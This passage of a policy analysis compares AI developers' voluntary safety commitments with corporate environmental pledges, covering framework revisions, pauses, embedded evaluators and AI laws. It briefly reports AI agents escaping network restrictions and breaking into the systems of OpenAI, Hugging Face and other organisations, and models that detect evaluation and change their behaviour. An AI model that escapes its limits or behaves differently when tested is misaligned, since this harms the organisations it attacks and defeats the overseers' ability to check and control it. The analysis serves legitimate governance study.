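Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could retrieve from the 12 developers, then tracked and coded 710 individual commitments across 12 revisions by seven companies. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, who has to act, what triggers it, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments.

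| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

These counts treat all commitments as equal, which can mislead. Meta's revision looks like a large improvement because it has 57 additions, but it also changed the rule for a model that reaches Meta's "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." The new rule still requires strong evidence that the safeguards work, so the change is smaller than the labels suggest. Even so, it could matter more than dozens of new sentences about procedure.

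If companies mainly weaken costly commitments, promises about what follows from a bad test result should weaken more often than promises about disclosure. Zhu's appendix lists 60 material changes to commitments about the consequences of a result, 47 to commitments about disclosure and 34 to commitments about security, but not how many of each weakened a commitment. It also omits how many commitments of each type the frameworks contained, so 60 changes might be a large share or a small one. Zhu's published coding sheet records the direction of every change, so other researchers could make the comparison.

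The appendix does show how openly companies described each type of change. Zhu compared the changes with each company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Companies did not say in these accounts that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction, for 69 percent of changes to disclosure, 55 percent of changes to security and 53 percent of changes to consequences. These differences are small for samples of this size and could be due to chance, but companies may have been more open about the changes most likely to attract attention.

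In individual cases, companies weakened commitments that took little effort to keep as well as more demanding ones. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to every twelve, which could have saved it only a few meetings. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to models for testing, but its 2025 revision left this to the company's discretion. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 rate, and later removed the "2x" figure.

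Stelling and colleagues examined two revisions by hand and found the same tendency. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with what competitors have already released. Neither company explained its changes clearly, so it is difficult to tell whether they made them because they had learned something or because they wanted more discretion.

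Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies some reason to promise less, because removing a promise avoids the risk of being fined for breaking it. Zhu's figures don't show a rush to weaken commitments. Weakening made up 78 percent of changes to existing commitments in the revisions before the law took effect and 72 percent afterwards. However, companies may have begun preparing for the law while it was still a bill.

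Zhu's figures have several other limits. He worked alone, and language models did much of the coding under his supervision, so no second person checked it independently. The models were Claude models from Anthropic, one of the companies he studied, though Anthropic's own revisions were not rated favorably. When the models recoded a sample, they agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had become weaker but much less closely on whether the company had announced the change, so the 75 percent figure is the more reliable result. He counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakening it, but the share is still 70 percent without those cases. The largest limit is that he studied texts, and a company can weaken the wording of a commitment without changing what its staff do, or keep the wording and ignore it.

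### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. This is one of the few safety promises with both a number and a deadline.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the promised share of compute and had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups so that safety would be part of all its work.

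OpenAI hasn't published figures that would show whether it is keeping the promise in some other form, and the four years don't end until July 2027. For now the promise resembles the corporate emissions targets that disappeared from company reports before their deadlines.

The promise also became smaller relative to OpenAI's resources as the company grew, because it referred to computing power secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then, it had promised 20 units to the work over four years, or 5 a year. Those 5 units would be 5% of its original computing power, but only 0.5% once it had 1,000 units. That should have made the promise easier to keep, but computing power was scarce, and OpenAI couldn't use the units it gave to safety research to train or sell a product. If Fortune's report is right, this case supports the common reading, although a dispute between the team and the company's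 management could also explain the refusals.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained the most expensive type of promise on the list. In September 2023, the company said it would pause training or delay releases whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what its competitors did.

Anthropic loosened this promise in stages. In October 2024 it replaced the general commitment with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels," while keeping a narrower promise to pause training if its security wasn't good enough. Zhu found no mention of this replacement in Anthropic's account of the revision. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated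 insiders. This time it published a marked-up copy showing the change.

Anthropic then applied the revised standard to Claude Opus 4, along with extra safeguards against people using the model to make weapons. It was therefore willing to spend staff and computing time on its framework. The May revision made that promise easier to keep just as it came due, but the company didn't drop it.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if others did not. Its new framework promises to delay development only if the company is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and the delay would last only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." Anthropic also dropped a commitment to delete a model's weights if it couldn't protect them.

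Anthropic gave its reasons at length. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, it would leave the field to less careful ones, which could make the world less safe. It also said that no single company could realistically provide some of the safeguards its framework required for more advanced models, and that it wanted to change the framework before its models became that advanced. Stelling and colleagues contrast this openness with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

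The argument could be right, since a pause by one developer may achieve little, just as one chemical company can do little about its industry's reputation. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023 and could have made the same argument then, so the argument doesn't by itself explain why the company changed its mind. By the time it did, the promise was closer to requiring a sacrifice. Anthropic may also have learned how difficult the safeguards were, or given up hope that governments would make its rivals do the same.

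Anthropic's new wording retains the promise for the situation in which it is easiest to keep, because a developer with a long lead can delay a model and still be first. Other companies have done something similar. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. These clauses resemble the conditions that trade associations attached to their goals in Climate VISION, except that they depend on what competitors do instead of what Congress does.

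### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, two AI developers accepted several delays that cost them money, although the preceding evidence might lead us to expect developers to refuse any such delay.

The delays followed a series of security failures. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a United Nations scientific panel's account of them. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around restrictions on their network access and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organizations.

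| Date (2026) | What the company did | Reason it gave or sources reported |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28 | It wanted to strengthen its controls first |
| August | Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks | It wanted to improve its security and alignment work |
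| September | OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools | An agent had got past its internet restrictions again |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model didn't reliably stay within the limits set for it |

OpenAI described the August pause in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported the September pause. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's account of the shelved release.

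These delays were probably expensive, because they affected OpenAI's newest models while Anthropic and Google were releasing theirs. They are good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes slow down for safety.

The pauses are weaker evidence that developers keep costly promises, because it isn't clear that the companies were keeping one. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting development of a model at the highest risk level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and in early August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI may therefore have paused in August partly to keep its promise. But it had also just learned that its agents had attacked another company, and any firm in that position would want to stop and find out what had gone wrong, if only to avoid lawsuits and a second attack.

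Almost every term in the keeping condition except the cost had moved in favor of stopping. The failures were public, so outsiders were watching, and another incident would have badly damaged OpenAI's reputation. A pause also protected the company's own systems and might have made new laws less likely. The pauses are consistent with the prediction that companies accept high costs when they have enough to lose by refusing. They don't show what a developer would do if its tests found a danger that nobody outside the company knew about, which is the situation the frameworks are for.

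The August pauses were also short. OpenAI restarted its largest run within the month, declared in early September that Astra had reached the highest risk level in cybersecurity, and began releasing a version with restricted cyber abilities two days later. That may have been the right decision if its new safeguards were good enough, but outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that they were.

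### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.

The money this promise requires is probably a smaller burden on a company than the access it gives evaluators. An evaluator who can read internal messages and talk to staff may discover that the company has broken other promises. In the keeping condition, embedded evaluators therefore raise q, the chance that outsiders notice a breach, for every commitment the company has made. Evaluators could also leak trade secrets or create new security risks, which gives even an honest company a reason to limit what they see.

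Anthropic moved first and, by its own account, had begun to keep the promise within five weeks. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to get employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

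Accenture may not be fully independent, because it also sells services built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but a business partner can have something to lose from a bad report without owning shares. Members of Responsible Care also chose their own auditors, and studies found no clear effect of those audits on pollution or accidents. METR is a nonprofit with less to gain, so its reports will be a better test.

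OpenAI's program had a more difficult start. In October the company fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalizing contracts with evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reposted CNBC report, includes both accounts. Nobody outside the company can check who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make any evaluator's access less useful.

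On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the access is much narrower than Altman had promised. Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

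OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. That is a reasonable defense of a pilot program, and the evaluators can use some of OpenAI's most sensitive research tools. But they need permission to talk to most employees, which means they have less access than an employee would, so OpenAI has so far kept a weaker version of its promise.

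The comparison with Anthropic is less certain than it looks. Apollo has publicly described the restrictions on its access, so critics could compare them with the pledge. "Employee-like" is Anthropic's own description of METR's access, and similar scrutiny might reveal restrictions there too.

Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Among other things, the companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. This commits them to far less than the September 12 pledge, because an independent auditor need not be able to read anyone's messages.

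The difference allows a company to keep one promise while letting another lapse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced the company to admit them. He also notes that OpenAI presents the program as meeting its commitments under the accord, which he thinks is plausibly true, but doesn't mention Altman's September pledge. If OpenAI widens the evaluators' access, it may turn out to have kept that pledge late. Otherwise, it will have replaced a demanding promise with an easier one that it can truthfully say it kept.

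## How far the environmental findings apply to AI developers

Researchers could study 33/50 because thousands of plants reported the same chemicals every year. A company could replace some of its solvent without risking its place in the market. AI developers publish much less, and a developer that pauses could lose its lead over rivals. But there are only about a dozen AI developers, and several governments have turned some of the developers' promises into legal duties.

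### Measuring harm

AI developers have no public record comparable to the Toxics Release Inventory for factories. Volunteers collect press reports of AI incidents, but developers don't have to contribute, so a secretive company can look safe. New laws require some reporting, though mostly to officials. From January 1, 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents to New York State within 72 hours. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. California exempts its reports too. It will give legislators a yearly summary that doesn't name developers, so researchers couldn't use it to compare them.

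The laws also leave out many incidents. In New York, for example, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's agents. The TRI, by contrast, records ordinary yearly releases, so researchers can follow a plant even if it never has an accident.

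Even a complete list of AI disasters might not show whether safety commitments worked. If ten developers each had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, the chance of a decade without one would be about 37 percent. If a commitment halved every developer's risk, that chance would rise to about 61 percent. A decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the commitment worked. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's estimates for chemical plants were uncertain even with hundreds of accidents to study.

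Researchers could instead follow the results of safety tests, but Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behavior. Rost argues that disclosure helps when a company is hiding reliable information but helps less when the information itself is unreliable. Rost presents this pattern as a hypothesis, based on six cases that only Rost rated.

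Companies can manipulate pollution measurements too. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and run cleaner during it. Regulators could eventually check those cars on the road, but nobody can safely let someone try to build a weapon with an AI model to see whether it helps.

Without a good measure of harm or a large comparison group, nobody can estimate how much a commitment improved safety. Outsiders can still track commitments, as researchers have done with corporate emissions targets and AI safety frameworks, to see whether a developer kept them.

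### What a pause costs

Much of the safety work in the frameworks resembles pollution control, in that a developer can choose how much to do and knows roughly what it will cost. For example, it can hire ten more testers or a hundred. The cost of a pause is harder to estimate because it depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

The hypothetical developer with $50 billion a year in sales loses about $400 million for each month that it delays a new model, so a three-month pause costs it $1.2 billion. If the pause also creates a 10 percent chance of permanently losing business worth $20 billion to a rival, the expected cost rises by $2 billion, to $3.2 billion. The possible loss of business to the rival accounts for most of that total and is the hardest part to estimate.

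If every rival paused too, the cost would fall back to about $1.2 billion. This problem is much smaller in the pollution studies, because a paint maker pays roughly the same to replace its solvent whatever its competitors do. Wildeford describes the AI case as a prisoner's dilemma in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. All the developers might be better off if they were all careful, but any one can gain customers by being less careful than the rest.

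Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modeled this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's safety level, s, is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. One unit of safety costs one unit of speed. If the teams know how capable the others are, the most safety that the leading team can afford is

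s = lead ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. Here e measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care which team wins, and at 1 it minds a rival's victory as much as a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the leader can be twice as careful. If it took more care than that, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake.

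These numbers illustrate the logic and are not estimates of the real odds. The model also has a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release new AI models every few months and share the market, so the pressure on them is probably weaker. Still, the model suggests why Anthropic would promise to delay only when it has a significant lead.

A developer can pause only part of its training for a limited time, as OpenAI did for two weeks in August 2026. A developer with a comfortable lead can probably absorb the losses from a short pause. Those losses jump when the pause outlasts the lead, and the developer can't be sure when that will happen.

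Long contracts add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it for years ahead. A developer has to pay under such contracts even if it pauses training. It wouldn't lose the whole sum, because it could still use the computers to serve existing customers or do safety research.

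The environmental evidence is therefore a reasonable guide to how developers will treat ordinary safety spending, but a poor guide to how they will treat a long pause, because few of the companies studied risked losing their market by keeping a promise. BP is one of the closer parallels. It would have had to give up much of its main business to meet its target, and it abandoned the target.

### Promises that fall due later

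A company in 33/50 promised to cut its toxic releases by a set percentage by a certain year, whereas many promises in AI developers' frameworks take effect only if a model crosses a danger threshold. The developer gets credit for such a promise when it publishes the framework, but may not have to act on it for years, if ever.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its framework will require the $3.2 billion pause. The expected cost of the promise is then $320 million, so making it is worthwhile if it brings $400 million in goodwill from customers, staff and officials. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer already has the goodwill and faces the full $3.2 billion cost, so it has a strong reason not to pause, even if it made the promise sincerely.

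Companies with emissions targets also got credit before meeting them, and most of those that missed their targets faced few consequences. But their deadlines were known in advance, whereas an AI developer runs many of the tests that determine whether its commitment has come due, and may have some freedom in interpreting the results. A developer can still report an unwelcome finding, as OpenAI did when it declared that Astra had reached the company's highest risk level in cybersecurity.

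Threshold promises also make a good record hard to interpret, because a developer that has never had to pause can truthfully say it has never broken its promise to pause.

AI developers write these promises themselves and can usually revise them, whereas EPA negotiated each company's goal in Climate Leaders. The environmental finding that firms limit their costs when they choose the goal should therefore apply at least as strongly to AI developers. Corporate climate targets are a closer match than Climate Leaders, because companies wrote them alone and replaced them when they wished.

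### Reasons developers might do better

Free riding should be less of a problem among AI developers because there are few of them, so each has more influence on whether a harsh law passes. But Europe's carmakers were also a small group, and they missed their goal. A few American companies also can't control what Chinese developers do, or what people do with models that anyone can download.

Von Knebel suggests that firms may worry less about the cost of joining a voluntary program as more competitors join, while the last holdout's reputation suffers more. That could help in AI, where persuading four or five companies might be enough to change what every large developer expects of the others.

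Developers can also monitor one another by using a rival's new model on the day it comes out and checking what the rival has published about safety. They know much less about models that rivals use only internally. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close behind risks losing its lead if it is cautious. Information about whether a rival is keeping its safety promises should have the opposite effect, since it makes cheating harder. Embedded evaluators could, in principle, provide that information without revealing how capable the next model is.

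Employees may matter more in AI than in the chemical industry. Von Knebel expects a responsible reputation to help most where skilled workers are scarce and can choose an employer on ethical grounds, and AI research fits this description well. Some researchers are worried about AI's risks. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

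It is less clear that worried employees can hold a company to its promises. After employees protested against a military project in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Wildeford, it later fired employees who protested against a contract with Israel, and it withdrew the promise in 2025. California protects some AI whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The environmental studies hardly cover pressure from employees.

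Self-interest is a better-supported reason for hope. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents, which hurt the company as well as its neighbors, but not pollution. An AI agent that breaks out of its restrictions can damage its developer's own systems, as OpenAI found, so developers should be fairly willing to pay to prevent this. They have less to gain from stopping a stranger from using a model to make a weapon, unless they expect lawsuits or new laws.

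Very large disasters weaken this incentive. *insurance liability ai*, a blog essay by Reddy, explains the problem with an example from nuclear power. If an accident would cost more than the whole company is worth, limiting the damage above that amount doesn't reduce what the company expects to pay. A developer worth $1 trillion loses at most $1 trillion, whether the disaster costs $2 trillion or $20 trillion. A precaution that limits the damage from $20 trillion to $2 trillion would greatly benefit the public but not the developer's shareholders. A precaution that makes the disaster less likely would benefit shareholders, though much less than it would benefit the public.

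### AI laws in December 2026

AI developers already face several laws, while firms in the environmental programs usually faced only the prospect of one. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares the three state laws.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
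| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits |

New York's tougher duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, these companies must put their frameworks into practice as well as publish them. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that they must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so officials will learn something about models that the public can't see.

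Keeping a promise can't prevent a law that already exists, so d in the keeping condition is zero for these laws. But breaking the promise may now bring a fine, which raises r.

Of the fines that California, New York and the EU can impose, only the EU's could plausibly change a decision about a costly pause, and only if the developer thought the EU would detect the breach and use its power to fine. California can charge up to $1 million per violation, which our hypothetical developer loses in less than two hours of delay. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can charge up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual sales. For a company with $50 billion in sales, that is $1.5 billion, or the loss from almost four months of delay.

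Breaking a promise could also be expensive for a developer in court. Wildeford notes that judges often decide whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. If most developers test for a danger, one that skips the test may have trouble defending itself after an accident. Lawyers for Canadian chemical companies had the same worry about Responsible Care.

The state laws mostly enforce promises that developers write for themselves. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the idea behind California's law as letting companies design their own precautions while the state checks their claims. It says California still has to settle, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be. If officials accept vague ones, a developer can avoid a fine by promising little. California does require a developer to publish its reasons for any material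 change to its framework, so weakening a promise should attract more attention than before.

American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a good argument for this flexible approach, defending mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But developers also helped limit the law. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened California's bill after the technology industry lobbied against it. This is the danger in Glachant's model, where lobbying weakens the penalty that is supposed to make a promise credible.

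Illinois's audits raise the same conflict-of-interest problem as Responsible Care, whose members chose their own auditors. Legislators in Utah are already discussing how to avoid such conflicts when companies select and pay their auditors, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Keith also reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said lawmakers must first decide what an audit should measure. Responsible Care's experience supports his point, because its auditors checked management systems instead of results.

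### The threat of a federal law

The threat of a federal law grew in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills that would go much further than the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by a Republican and a Democrat, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Another bill would pause advanced AI development until the government created a safety agency.

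Passing any of them will be difficult. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither is close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump. Of the three panelists Keith quotes, two did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and the third questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

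Even when a law is likely, it gives developers a reason to keep their promises only if keeping them makes the law less likely to pass. A serious accident would probably help a bill pass, so every developer has a reason to prevent accidents. It is much less clear that legislators would drop a bill because one company published its test results on time.

Some companies may also want a federal law. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the industry's campaign for a single national standard. A mild federal law that replaced stricter state ones would save developers money. M in the keeping condition would then be negative, and preventing the law would give a developer no reason to behave well.

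That became less likely on November 19, when Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year were made without a statute.

The environmental evidence on regulatory threats is hard to apply to AI developers. Metal finishers faced one proposed rule that most of them wanted to avoid, but AI developers face several competing bills and may oppose one while supporting another.

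### Chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

Von Knebel wrote his case study of Responsible Care partly to draw lessons for AI standards. He is fairly hopeful that AI standards can start weak and improve, because the chemical industry tightened its code over time. But the American program took about 17 years to make outside certification mandatory. If AI took as long, counting from Anthropic's first framework in 2023, outside certification would become mandatory for AI developers around 2040.

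So far, AI frameworks have also mostly moved the other way, judging by Zhu's count of changes to existing commitments. Von Knebel acknowledges that standards can quickly become outdated when a technology changes fast, and that weak ones can create a false sense of security. He also suggests that weak early standards may matter less in AI because public perception matters less there. That looks doubtful now, because in one exit poll from November 2026, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

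His most distinctive advice is to focus on the few most influential developers and have an especially responsible one lead the effort. In the chemical industry, large companies helped smaller ones install pollution controls, which made the program cheaper to join. A leading AI developer could similarly share its safety methods. But if it also slowed down when others didn't, it might lose the lead that drew their attention.

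In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation for groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. They consider industry bodies key to improving safety in both industries. Nuclear power and aviation differ from the chemical industry in ways that made promises easier to keep.

Nuclear power companies had a strong reason to care about each other's mistakes. American utilities set up their safety institute in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they feared another accident anywhere could end the industry. The law also makes reactor owners contribute to a common fund if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's insurance. Many utilities had regional monopolies and could recover safety costs from their customers, so they didn't lose business to less careful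 companies.

Airlines compete fiercely, but mostly on price and service. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) credits the industry's safety record partly to airlines sharing data and not competing on safety. Since 1976, for example, pilots and other staff have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a NASA program, with some protection from penalties. Regulators can also ground an airline that ignores a danger, and airlines cannot hide a crash.

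In 1998 American airlines, manufacturers and regulators set a goal of cutting the risk of death on commercial flights by 80 percent in ten years, and they reported a cut of 83 percent. As with Responsible Care's own figures, there was no comparison group, and better aircraft and air traffic systems would have saved lives anyway. People also tend to choose nuclear power and aviation as examples because safety improved there, so these cases can't show how often industry bodies succeed.

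AI developers resemble both kinds of industry. Like nuclear utilities, they are few, and a disaster at one would hurt the others' reputations. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, which suggests that developers treat a rival's accident as a warning. But they compete over the capabilities that may be dangerous, and a slower company can lose customers immediately. No American regulator can yet order a developer to withdraw a model simply because it is dangerous, although the EU can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw one.

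The nuclear and aviation examples therefore show what might make AI developers' promises more reliable, such as a regulator with the power to act and penalties shared across the industry. They are not good evidence that developers will keep their promises under present conditions.

### Two commitments with assumed numbers

The table applies the keeping condition to two commitments to show how much these differences matter. The cheap one is to publish a test report with each new model, and the expensive one is the three-month pause. The pause appears twice, once when only the developer knows about the danger and once after a public accident. All the numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration.

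| $ million | Publish a test report | Pause after a private warning | Pause after a public accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (c) | 5 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Private gain (g) | 1 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Expected reputation loss avoided (q·r) | 9 | 300 | 2,700 |
| Expected regulation avoided (d·M) | 2 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total benefit | 12 | 700 | 4,700 |
| Does the developer keep it? | Yes | No | Yes |

Anyone can see that a test report is missing, so the chance of detection is 90 percent, and the developer would lose $10 million in goodwill. Breaking the promise to pause would cost it $3 billion in reputation if outsiders found out. The chance that they would find out is 10 percent after a private warning and 90 percent after a public accident. A public accident would also make another seem more likely and Congress more willing to act, which would raise the other two benefits of keeping the promise.

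Suppose that embedded evaluators raise the chance of detection after a private warning to 90 percent. The total benefit of pausing rises to $3.1 billion, just short of the cost, so the developer still doesn't pause. If the developer also risks the EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion, the benefit rises to about $4.5 billion and it pauses. The fine would not be enough without the evaluators, because at a 10 percent chance of detection it adds only $150 million to the benefit.

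Cooperation would make a bigger difference. If rivals paused too, the cost would fall to $1.2 billion, and the developer would keep its promise as long as the chance of detection was at least 27 percent. These thresholds depend on the assumptions, especially the assumed value of the lead. But the calculation suggests that outside checks may have to be combined with penalties or cooperation to make an expensive promise credible.

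### Which findings apply

A finding about polluters should apply to AI developers only if it depends on conditions that the two groups share. The last column of the table is a judgment about how reliable the comparison is.

| Environmental finding | Condition it depends on | Does the condition hold for AI? | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms limit their costs when they write the goal | Firms choose and word their own goals | Yes, and they can revise them later | Strong |
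| Many targets disappear before anyone can call them missed | Few outsiders track them, and silence costs little | Mostly, though researchers now track frameworks | Fairly strong |
| Outside audits of procedures do little | Auditors don't check results, and firms choose them | For some audits, but embedded evaluators may see more | Moderate |
| A program can improve safety where accidents hurt the firm | The firm bears much of the harm | For agents that attack their developer's systems, less so for misuse | Moderate |
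| Firms in high-cost industries meet fewer targets | Cost depends mainly on the firm's own operations | For testing and security, but not for a pause | Moderate for ordinary spending, weak for pauses |
| Regulatory threats reduce harm | Firms want to avoid the law, and good behavior makes it less likely | Unclear, because developers may want some laws | Weak |
| About 61 percent of companies met their 2020 emissions targets | Promises have comparable numbers and dates | No | None |

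The 61 percent figure is the least useful here, although it is the easiest to quote, because it does not estimate how likely an AI developer is to keep a promise to stop.
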